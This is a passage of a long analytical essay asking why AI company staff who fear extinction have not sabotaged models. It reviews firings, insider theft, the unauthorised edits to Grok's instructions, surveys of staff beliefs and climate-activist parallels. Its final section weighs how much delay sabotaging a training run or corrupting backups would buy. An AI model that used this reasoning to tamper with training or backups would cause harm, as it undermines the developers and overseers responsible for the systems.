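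- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had once given her that access for recruiting work. She says she asked it to take the access away almost a year earlier, later opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it.

In their joint letter of 8 October, they also deny being The Information's source. They say they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies being the source.

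Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had posted on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, had posted on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The company had tolerated both remarks and had put Korbak on the METR project. If it had wanted to silence critics, it could have done so earlier and more easily. The disappearing messages don't prove a leak, but had they been kept, they could have been the best evidence against one.

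OpenAI has never said publicly what information the three mishandled. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which made it less clear what she had done wrong. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private. That is a decent reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the people it fired, and Balesni has publicly invited the company to put them in writing. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record includes the case of Aschenbrenner, which nobody outside the company has been able to settle.

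The public facts do not show that any of the three leaked, so the case should not be counted as a proven leak. OpenAI's account is that staff passed secrets to a safety researcher, while the three maintain that they lost their jobs over authorised conversations. Nobody has accused any of them of damaging anything.

### Developments since the dismissals

On the day the news broke, Casar said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Their eleven sets of questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to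 safety groups.

Casar had recently co-sponsored a bill to pause advanced AI development, so he is not neutral. Still, the questions are the right ones, and specific answers would settle much of the dispute.

OpenAI had until 13 November to reply, and there appears to be no public report that it did. It was not obliged to, because the letter came from members of the minority party. Greg Casar's office had already complained that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld information he had asked for in earlier letters about security. Casar's party, the Democrats, takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gains the power to subpoena, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A committee could then demand the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation if its members wanted them.

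The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out outside evaluators. The company has not excluded them outright. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its safety work from within. The three say the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi agrees but welcomes the programme as a start.

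The terms govern how staff may talk to outsiders. One of the four, Apollo Research, can have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must first involve OpenAI, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI says that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The rules remove some of the uncertainty that hurt Korbak and Balesni, since employees can now find out which conversations the company allows. But the rules do little for an employee who wants to raise a worry without the company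 knowing.

Korbak said in October that former colleagues were telling him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but three sudden dismissals probably did have that effect. The dismissals did not stop people at OpenAI and Anthropic from talking to the press. Mills' report appeared less than two months later. Firing people over contact with outside researchers may push others towards reporters, whose sources are harder for a company to identify.

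### Weights that escaped

Two sets of model weights from well-known developers have leaked. There is no good evidence that company staff were responsible for either leak, though people sometimes cite them as leaks by insiders.

Meta announced its model LLaMA in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a copy was circulating through the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who could have been a Meta employee, but many people outside the company had legitimate copies by then. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model.

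Neither leak looks like an attempt to slow AI down. Both companies were already moving towards giving weights away, and Meta released LLaMA's successor for general download that July. A developer loses control of weights once it gives copies to outsiders, but that security lesson has little to do with employees who fear the technology.

### What is missing

No employee of a frontier developer appears to have published a bulk archive of internal documents to warn about the dangers of AI. It is certainly possible to take one. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, as Meta was then called, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and to the press. She was worried about harm to teenagers and about political violence. The staff who fear extinction have produced no equivalent,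 and the ones who speak in public often stay general. In June 2024, when current and former OpenAI employees were calling the company's race for AGI reckless, a column about them carried the title Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

Worried staff also appear never to have released or destroyed a model's weights. Some of these absences are more certain than others. A public archive or weights posted online would be hard to miss, although an anonymous uploader might give no motive. A company could keep the destruction of a copy secret. An employee could also have given a large archive to an official or journalist who has so far used only a few pages. Some disclosures to officials come to light only by chance or through a further leak. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, told Altman that he had obtained a copy of a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the chairman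 of the Securities and Exchange Commission about agreements that they believed illegally restricted what staff could say.

Staff tend to disclose information that helps outsiders judge a company but doesn't help a rival copy its models. Balesni and Aschenbrenner both say they removed sensitive material before sharing a document, so by their own accounts they withheld about the same kind of information. Staff may keep technical secrets out of conscience, or equally out of prudence, since fewer people know those secrets, which makes a leaker easier to find, and leaking them risks a heavier penalty.

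Staff of frontier developers do leak, mostly to reporters and mostly to expose what they consider bad conduct or danger, so the premise has to be narrower than "insiders do not leak". None of them is publicly known to have released a bulk archive or model weights, or damaged a model, a training run or a backup, for safety reasons. This narrower claim is harder to explain by timidity alone, because some of these people have broken confidentiality at companies that hunt for leakers and fire those they suspect. If fear of punishment is what prevents sabotage, it must deter sabotage much more strongly than it deters talking to a journalist.

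## Known sabotage and theft by insiders at AI companies

Insiders have deleted AI companies' data, disrupted their training runs, stolen their trade secrets and, according to federal prosecutors, bugged a conference room. None of these people is known to have acted out of fear of AI, but their cases show what insiders at such companies have managed to do, what they wanted and how they were caught. Only two cases have ended in a criminal conviction, and the rest are allegations or a company's own account.

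### Deleted data and disrupted training

The one conviction for sabotage comes from Beijing, and the company was not a frontier developer. Sina's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) identifies the man only by his surname, Wang. He joined a technology company in January 2024 as an algorithm engineer in its AI short-drama department. That September he wiped data from the company's servers because he wanted to use their computing power for outside jobs and to train his own models. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at 89 terabytes of models and training data, though an AI system wrote that summary.

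All of the company's AI development stopped. But the loss was only about 204,000 yuan (roughly $29,000), which covered the staff time and computing power needed to repair the data. Such a small loss suggests that the company could recover or rebuild much of what Wang had deleted.

Wang insisted throughout that he had deleted the data by mistake. Prosecutors went through the messages on his phone, found that he had long used the company's resources for private work, and concluded that he had deleted the data on purpose. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to repay the loss, and a higher court upheld the judgment. According to Sina, this was Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

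Wang's defence could easily have worked, because a careless deletion does the same damage as a malicious one, and only his private messages showed which his was. An engineer who sabotaged something out of fear of AI, had no sideline and told nobody might seem merely careless.

The closest thing to sabotage at a frontier developer happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which trains its own large models. In October 2024 the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models for a research project. It had dismissed him in August. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance said that rumours of an incident involving more than 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its main models.

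ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court that November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). He reportedly denied responsibility, and no judgment appears to be public, so the accusation remains unconfirmed. If it is true, an intern was able to disrupt model training at a large AI company.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Twice in 2025, xAI blamed an employee for changing, without permission, the instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before every conversation. In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said a recent hire from OpenAI had made the change, thinking it would help. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its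 review process to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic.

xAI withdrew both changes quickly and promised stricter checks after the second. It has not publicly named either employee and does not appear to have taken either to court. Nobody outside the company can confirm its account of the May incident. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, and some outsiders doubted that a rogue employee was to blame.

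These incidents are borderline cases of sabotage. An employee who believes he is helping the company is not trying to damage it, and the only evidence of the motive for the May change is its content. The changes also did not alter the model's weights, so xAI could undo them by restoring the old text. But by xAI's account, one person could, without approval, change the answers a frontier developer's product gave the public, and it reflects poorly on the company that users were the ones who noticed.

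### Theft for a new company or a new job

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where it trains AI models. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he took confidential files about Google's chips and about the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, an expanded indictment in 2025 raised the number of files he allegedly took to more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages.

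Ding stood to make money from the stolen files. A Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer at $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares, according to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

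According to the original indictment, Google discovered how much Ding had taken only after it learned, in late December 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The theft had begun more than eighteen months earlier.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. He ruled that no rational jury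 could have found it proven that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

The seven theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

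In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require a jury verdict, and these do not revive the counts that Chhabria dismissed. News stories that describe Ding as convicted of stealing on behalf of China are therefore wrong as things stand. The courts have found that he stole from Google, and the evidence suggests he did so to advance his own career.

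The case against Xuechen Li is much less advanced. Li joined xAI in early 2024 and was one of about twenty early engineers on Grok. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential material on the day he gained access to about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days after the alleged copying, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, according to *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). xAI says that he admitted the theft in person and in a handwritten document.

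xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. She dismissed the suit with prejudice, meaning that xAI cannot bring it again (Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). That settles OpenAI's part in the matter but not Li's. No court appears to have decided whether he took what xAI says he took, and no criminal charge against him seems to be public.

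In a similar dispute, OpenAI and Apple accuse each other of taking trade secrets. Apple sued first, and now lists at least 481 trade secrets that it says OpenAI obtained through people it hired from Apple, which OpenAI denies (Mekelburg, in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). In November 2026, OpenAI alleged that a man who had worked there for six months before returning to Apple sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his own phone numbers, and then presented OpenAI's projects to Apple's executives (WAM, *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers*, 2026). The dispute is about consumer devices, and it resembles those that technology companies had over departing engineers long before any of their staff worried that AI could cause human extinction.

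### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room that its executives used. The company says it used its own AI models to trace the device, identified an employee and went to the FBI. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him.

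The company found the device about two days after somebody installed it, but prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). If so, he had been recording colleagues for weeks. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

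Officials treated the arrest as a national security matter from the start. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, spoke of counterintelligence, and prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Their filing said he might have made the recordings to improve his own business prospects, to aid a foreign government, "or both" (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). His lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government or stole trade secrets for it.

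The charge is much narrower. A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Days later one of them told the court that Alfozan did have trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since having such material doesn't prove he stole it, but they show that the investigation is unfinished.

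In October, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held because he might flee. Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, although his lawyers pointed out that he also had an interview for American citizenship in November. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors have since asked for him to go back into custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants more time.

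### Why they did it

Motives are harder to establish than acts, and the evidence for them varies a great deal from one person to the next.

| Insider | Motive | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Beijing engineer | Computing power for private work | Criminal conviction, upheld on appeal |
| ByteDance intern | Grievance over resources | Press reports; he reportedly denies the act |
| xAI employee, February 2025 | Shielding Musk and Trump from criticism | The content of the change; xAI says the employee meant to help |
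| xAI employee, May 2025 | Politics | The content of the change |
| Linwei Ding, Google | His own business in China | Trial evidence; theft convictions under appeal |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | A job at a rival | xAI's lawsuit |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Private gain, helping a foreign government, or both | Prosecutors' suggestion; he denies working for Saudi Arabia |

Private gain is the best-documented motive. No court has yet upheld a claim that an insider in any of these cases acted for foreign interests, though that motive gets most of the headlines. Chhabria rejected the claim in Ding's case, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan on that basis.

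The list, which runs to the start of December 2026, includes no case motivated by fear of AI. A prosecution for wrecking a model at OpenAI or Anthropic would be hard to overlook, given how much coverage one recording device received. An act that has not reached court could more easily be missed. Wang's deletion made the news almost two years after it happened, and prosecutors announced Ding's indictment about 22 months after he took the first files. If an employee damaged something in the summer of 2026, when alarm among staff was rising, the public might not know about it yet.

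The known cases probably also over-represent people who wanted money. Ding had to find investors and Wang had to find customers, and doing so created the evidence that exposed or convicted them. Someone who wanted only to delay a model would need neither. Colleagues might still notice a failed training run, but they would have less reason to suspect a crime.

These cases are weaker evidence that insiders have the opportunity to sabotage AI models than they seem. Ding needed only to read Google's files, and a person can bug a meeting without access to any model. The insiders who changed or deleted something worked at ByteDance, xAI and a Beijing company that few people would call a frontier developer. No comparable act is publicly known at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Damaging a model might therefore be much harder for frightened staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, where most of the public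 warnings have come from, than it allegedly was for the ByteDance intern.

The rewards differ too. Wang wanted free computing power, and Ding wanted his own company. An employee who sabotaged a model to protect humanity would also risk prison, but would share any benefit with everyone else.

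## The view that few staff believe it, and that those who do leave

The simplest explanation for the lack of sabotage is that hardly anyone who could commit it expects a catastrophe. On this view, most staff at frontier developers never believed the warnings, and the minority who did have mostly resigned. The two claims need separate evidence, because a company could have many believers who stayed, or very few to begin with.

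### The argument from behaviour

Goedecke's sceptical readers thought that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing data centres. A more careful version of their argument leaves out the bombs:

1. People who thought their own work might kill everyone would do something drastic to stop it.
2. The staff of frontier developers have done nothing drastic.
3. Therefore they do not think their work might kill everyone, whatever they say.

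The first premise is strong. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and most people would break a rule or damage property to save one life. The argument also requires only one believer to commit sabotage, and more than a thousand AI employees have signed a letter warning about the pace of the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* offers the analogy of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. We would expect that person to do more than post about the danger and go back to work.

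The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second depends on what counts as drastic. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which most people would call drastic. But Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples. She also quotes the reporter Ian Krietzberg, who points out that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company. Coxon was willing to lose money over his fear but did not even leak, which is a problem for the first premise.

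The first premise also assumes that the employee already has something dangerous to sabotage. GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about technology that might soon develop and improve itself. Because the system he fears does not exist yet, destroying today's model would not remove the danger, and someone who shares his view may expect to have time for lawful methods.

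The percentages are also less precise than they look. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who says 10% because 1% sounds complacent and 50% sounds hysterical has not calculated the figure, and may not feel that 800 million lives depend on what he does next. The first premise is far more plausible for people who think disaster is more likely than not. Kokotajlo is one of them, but he had already left OpenAI when he told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

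### What staff say they believe

Others at Anthropic share Hubinger's fear. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September 2026 that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". He was speaking for himself, not the company, Nolan reports, and he added that more senior employees were more concerned. If he is right, the fear is not limited to a few junior staff. But he gave no figures, and his remark also implies that concern is weaker among less senior employees, who make up most of the staff.

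Some leaders may understate their fear. According to Axios, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and admit in private that they are afraid. Many outsiders instead suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Some took Hubinger's post for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale.

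Goedecke has a good answer to the marketing theory, which is that people feared AI before anyone had a chatbot to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape this school of thought, was publishing papers about extinction by superintelligent AI by 2008, and researchers have traded estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of disaster, since about 2010. This history is strong evidence that the people who developed the idea were sincere, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of people the companies have hired since.

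No survey of staff at frontier developers appears to be public, so nobody can give a reliable percentage for them. The available surveys cover the wider field. Nolan cites one from 2022 by AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. AI Impacts contacted people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and about 17% responded.

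An open question gave a very different impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what 3,718 researchers said worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, and the share was the same in industry as in universities. More mentioned the control or alignment of future systems.

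These results are compatible. A researcher who has to give a probability may write 5%, but think first of fraud or surveillance when asked an open question about their worries. Answers to the open question are probably better for predicting sabotage, since people rarely risk prison over a danger that doesn't come to mind when they are asked what worries them.

Even people who specialise in the risk are hard to poll. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He received 44 replies, about 38%, and warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered. A survey of company staff would have the same problem, and respondents might also wonder whether their employer would see their answers.

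The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are a rough substitute for a survey. A copy of the list made on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, of which 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. The figures fit Coxon's impression that people at Anthropic had taken in the stakes and many at OpenAI had not. But nobody asked the signers how likely they thought extinction was. The count could also understate worry among staff. Although Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed, 267 people signed anonymously, so other worried employees may well have preferred not to sign at all.

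An OpenAI researcher wrote in an informal online discussion that most of the company's staff have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading, much as the average Amazon employee has no strong opinion on the future of delivery drones. In the researcher's view, they care about their pay, whether they enjoy the work, their colleagues and their families. This is one person's impression of one company, but it fits the answers to the open question and doesn't require anyone to be lying. Staff could be indifferent to extinction even though it would affect them as much as anyone. People often have no considered opinion about things that could affect them enormously, and they are even less likely to make sacrifices for one.

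The evidence points to a worried minority, probably larger at Anthropic than elsewhere, among many colleagues with no firm view.

### How worried people drop out

Hiring and turnover may help to keep worried staff in the minority. According to the same researcher, many people who take the risk of extinction seriously refuse to work for OpenAI. Others will presumably accept only a safety job. The people most willing to train models are therefore likely to be those least troubled by the work.

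Some worried people join anyway and find they have less influence than they hoped. The obvious example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly got a small fraction of the computing power the company had promised it. It is also stressful to care deeply about a danger while everyone else is busy with the next product. The researcher thought most of the worried people who had left OpenAI resigned because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and that Aschenbrenner was the only one the company had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs. Those remarks do not cover the dismissals of October 2026.

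As a company grows, the believers who stay become a smaller share of its staff. The researcher says that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, and that recruits from Google and Amazon bring those companies' habits and tend to stick together. Preserving the early culture would require hiring only people who shared it, which is hardly possible at that speed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are worried about its technology. The workforce doubles every year, a fifth of the worried staff resign every year, nobody else leaves, and 5% of new recruits are worried. After two years, the worried share has fallen from 20% to about 7%, but the number of worried employees has risen from 200 to about 270. The falling share can leave worried staff isolated and change what the company does, but it does much less to explain the lack of sabotage, because sabotage takes only one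 person.

Managers may drive out worried staff without meaning to, by looking for people who "fit the culture" or leaving a safety team short of resources. A company also has a financial reason to drift in this direction, because its shareholders lose their whole investment whether it goes bankrupt or the world ends. If it had to choose between racing ahead, with some risk to everyone's lives, and going slowly, with a slightly larger risk of bankruptcy, then on financial grounds alone it should race.

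Even if all the employees wanted the company to go slowly, they might fail to slow it down. Each would have to object without knowing whether the others would, and the company could replace the few who did. It could also keep the most alarming information within a small team. A company full of decent, frightened people could then behave as if nobody there were worried, so outsiders would learn little about the staff's beliefs from its conduct.

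This theory of selection is hard to test, because a critic who finds no policy of rejecting worried applicants can always blame something subtler, such as the tone of the interviews. It would help to know how often worried and unworried staff resign, and how many people turned down offers and why, but no company appears to have published either. Perhaps any large company ends up with a workforce without strong views, but that explanation is less convincing for OpenAI than for Amazon. OpenAI started with many people who held strong views, and their loss of influence needs explaining. The theory also implies that the company has overruled its employees. Many would reply that they want the company to prosper because they expect a rival to do worse with the same power.

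Anthropic probably also draws worried people in, because its reputation for caution attracts some who would not work for OpenAI. This may be why it supplied nearly half the signatures. Worried people sometimes join OpenAI too. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

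Staff who leave often take a long time to do so. Coxon spent three years at the two companies before he resigned. In the last months before resigning, such a person still has access and a strong motive, and has less to lose than a colleague who plans to stay. Departures can prevent sabotage only if people leave before they would consider it.

### The same puzzle about climate change

Climate activists offer a test of the argument from behaviour, because people have asked the same question about them. In the London Review of Books in 2007, the novelist John Lanchester called it "strange and striking" that they had committed no acts of terrorism, given how strongly they felt and how easy the targets were. He calculated that fifty people who each vandalised four SUVs a night could damage six thousand in a month. He wondered whether activists were too nice or too educated for such acts, but noted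 that terrorists are often highly educated. He also suggested that even the people who felt most strongly could not, on some level, quite believe in climate change.

Lanchester included himself, saying he did not want to think about the subject. He suspected that people avoided it because, once they started, they would have to think about nothing else. He also described a case in which public caution hid private alarm. During Britain's scare over BSE, or mad cow disease, a senior biologist he questioned told him only what the evidence did not show, but he heard that she was privately begging people to stop eating beef. Coxon makes a similar claim about AI executives.

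The Swedish writer Andreas Malm took up the question in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He called it "Lanchester's paradox", and his publisher, Verso Books, describes it as the book's central motivation. As Upping the Anti's *We Will Behave Calmly and Carefully* explains, Malm blamed the activists' commitment to strategic pacifism, the doctrine that a movement can win great changes only by staying peaceful, rather than disbelief. A person can also hear the case for sabotage and reject it, as Martin (2024) does in *Sabotage is the wrong climate radicalism* while sharing Malm's concern about the climate.

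Environmental sabotage had been fairly common shortly before Lanchester wrote, but over smaller harms than climate change. *A Coal Mine for Every Wildfire* (Butler, 2021) reports that the FBI attributed more than 600 crimes between 1996 and 2002 to the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. The crimes, most of them arson, caused $43 million of damage. One fire at a Colorado ski resort cost $12 million, and the group behind it acted in the name of the lynx, whose last habitat in the state was under threat. If people acted more drastically the greater the harm they feared, climate change should have led to more arson than concern for the lynx did, so the norms of a person's group seem to matter more than the size of the harm.

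Some climate activists did later turn to sabotage. About ten years after Lanchester's essay, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, two members of the Catholic Worker movement, repeatedly damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States and then admitted it to increase the political effect. The earlier lack of sabotage was therefore a poor basis for concluding that nobody in the climate movement believed in the danger enough to act.

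Climate scientists resemble AI staff more closely than activists do, because they know the subject and have careers to lose. *Climate futures* cites a survey of more than 9,000 scientists in which 10% reported taking direct action. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* compares that figure with the 45% who said they were willing to join non-violent civil disobedience. Even for legal protest, 47% were willing but only 23% had taken part. Scientists who held back mentioned a lack of time and skills, fear for their credibility or job prospects, and not knowing how to start. Not knowing any activists was another barrier, according to *Actions speak louder than words*.

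These reasons do not include disbelief, although scientists who doubted the danger would hardly have said they were willing to break the law over it. It is also easier to say one is willing to act than to do it. The survey does suggest that conviction makes some difference, since climate researchers took part in about twice as many civic actions, on average, as scientists in other fields. But many people who appear sincere do nothing, even when the action is legal. The first premise of the argument from behaviour requires a much closer link between belief and action.

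A weaker version of Lanchester's suspicion still holds. Butler describes what Malm and his co-authors call "implicatory denial", in which people accept the facts but live as if they had no implications. George Marshall's *Don't Even Think About It*, which the London Review of Books discussed in 2014, is about why information on the climate doesn't make people demand action.

Something similar may happen at AI companies. According to Axios, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", which implies that a person can know the stakes without internalising them. Goedecke has been on the fringes of this world all his adult life and takes the arguments seriously, but admits that extinction still seems too silly to believe. An engineer in that state of mind could sincerely tell a pollster that the risk is 10% and still keep working.

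Greenhouse gases come from millions of sources, whereas a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A frightened AI employee therefore has more reason than a climate activist to think one act could matter. This difference favours the sceptics, because it makes the first premise somewhat stronger for AI than for the climate.

### Believers who stay

This view cannot explain someone like Hubinger, who voiced his concerns under his own name while working at Anthropic. Nolan reports that, besides estimating the risk, Hubinger said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

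Dismissing such people as insincere would leave no employee who could count against the view, because anyone who voices fear has either resigned, as the view predicts, or stayed and so must not mean it. Hubinger's statement would also be odd marketing, since few companies would choose to announce, weeks before a planned share sale, that they lack a plan for controlling their future product. Implicatory denial doesn't fit either, because these people spend their working days on the problem.

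Selection may still explain which jobs many of the believers take. Hubinger and Marks both work on trying to make AI safer, so they can act on their fear every day without breaking a rule. If all the worried staff worked in such teams, few of them might have the access to damage a training run. But akrolsmir's copy of the list includes several people who work on pretraining at OpenAI, and Coxon signed it while doing that work at Anthropic. Their signatures suggest that some people in the teams closest to the training runs are also concerned about the pace of AI, and these signers were still in those teams when they signed.

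## The view that staff believe it and reject sabotage

Worried staff who have stayed in their jobs may have considered sabotage and decided it was a bad idea. People who fear AI have published several reasons against it, most of them practical. Someone could accept all of these reasons and still expect a catastrophe.

### How much time sabotage would buy

Few people are more alarmed about AI than Yudkowsky, yet in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) he argues that unlawful violence could not prevent the disaster he expects. Most of his reasoning applies equally to sabotage. He thinks that stopping one executive, researcher or company would not change where AI is heading. The supply of specialised chips limits the industry, so if one company were ruined, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single researcher holds an essential secret either. If the person about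 to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Closing 5% of AI research would add less than 5% to the time available, because researchers work in parallel.

Suppose four developers are working towards the same dangerous level of capability and would reach it in months 10, 11, 12 and 13. An employee at one of them destroys work that takes two months to redo, and the other three carry on at the same speed.

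- If the employee's company was in the lead, it now arrives in month 12. The runner-up still arrives in month 11, so the world gains one month.
- If the company was in any other position, the leader still arrives in month 10, and the world gains nothing.

An employee who has no idea which company is ahead therefore has a one in four chance of gaining a month, or about a week on average. The time gained depends on the gaps between the companies. If the leader were at least two months ahead, sabotaging it would gain the full two months, but if two companies were tied for first, sabotaging one would gain nothing. The sabotaged company might also cut its safety tests short to catch up, which could leave everyone worse off.

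Two months is a generous assumption, since a company with sound backups might lose only days. Damage to the backups would matter more. Engineers who notice a missing file can restore a copy, but if somebody has altered the copies and nobody knows when, they can't trust any of them until they have checked, and they may have to return to a much older version or repeat the work. It would be odd for a frightened employee to want this, because if the company failed to notice, it might release a model that behaved in ways nobody intended, which is close to the danger the employee was trying to prevent.

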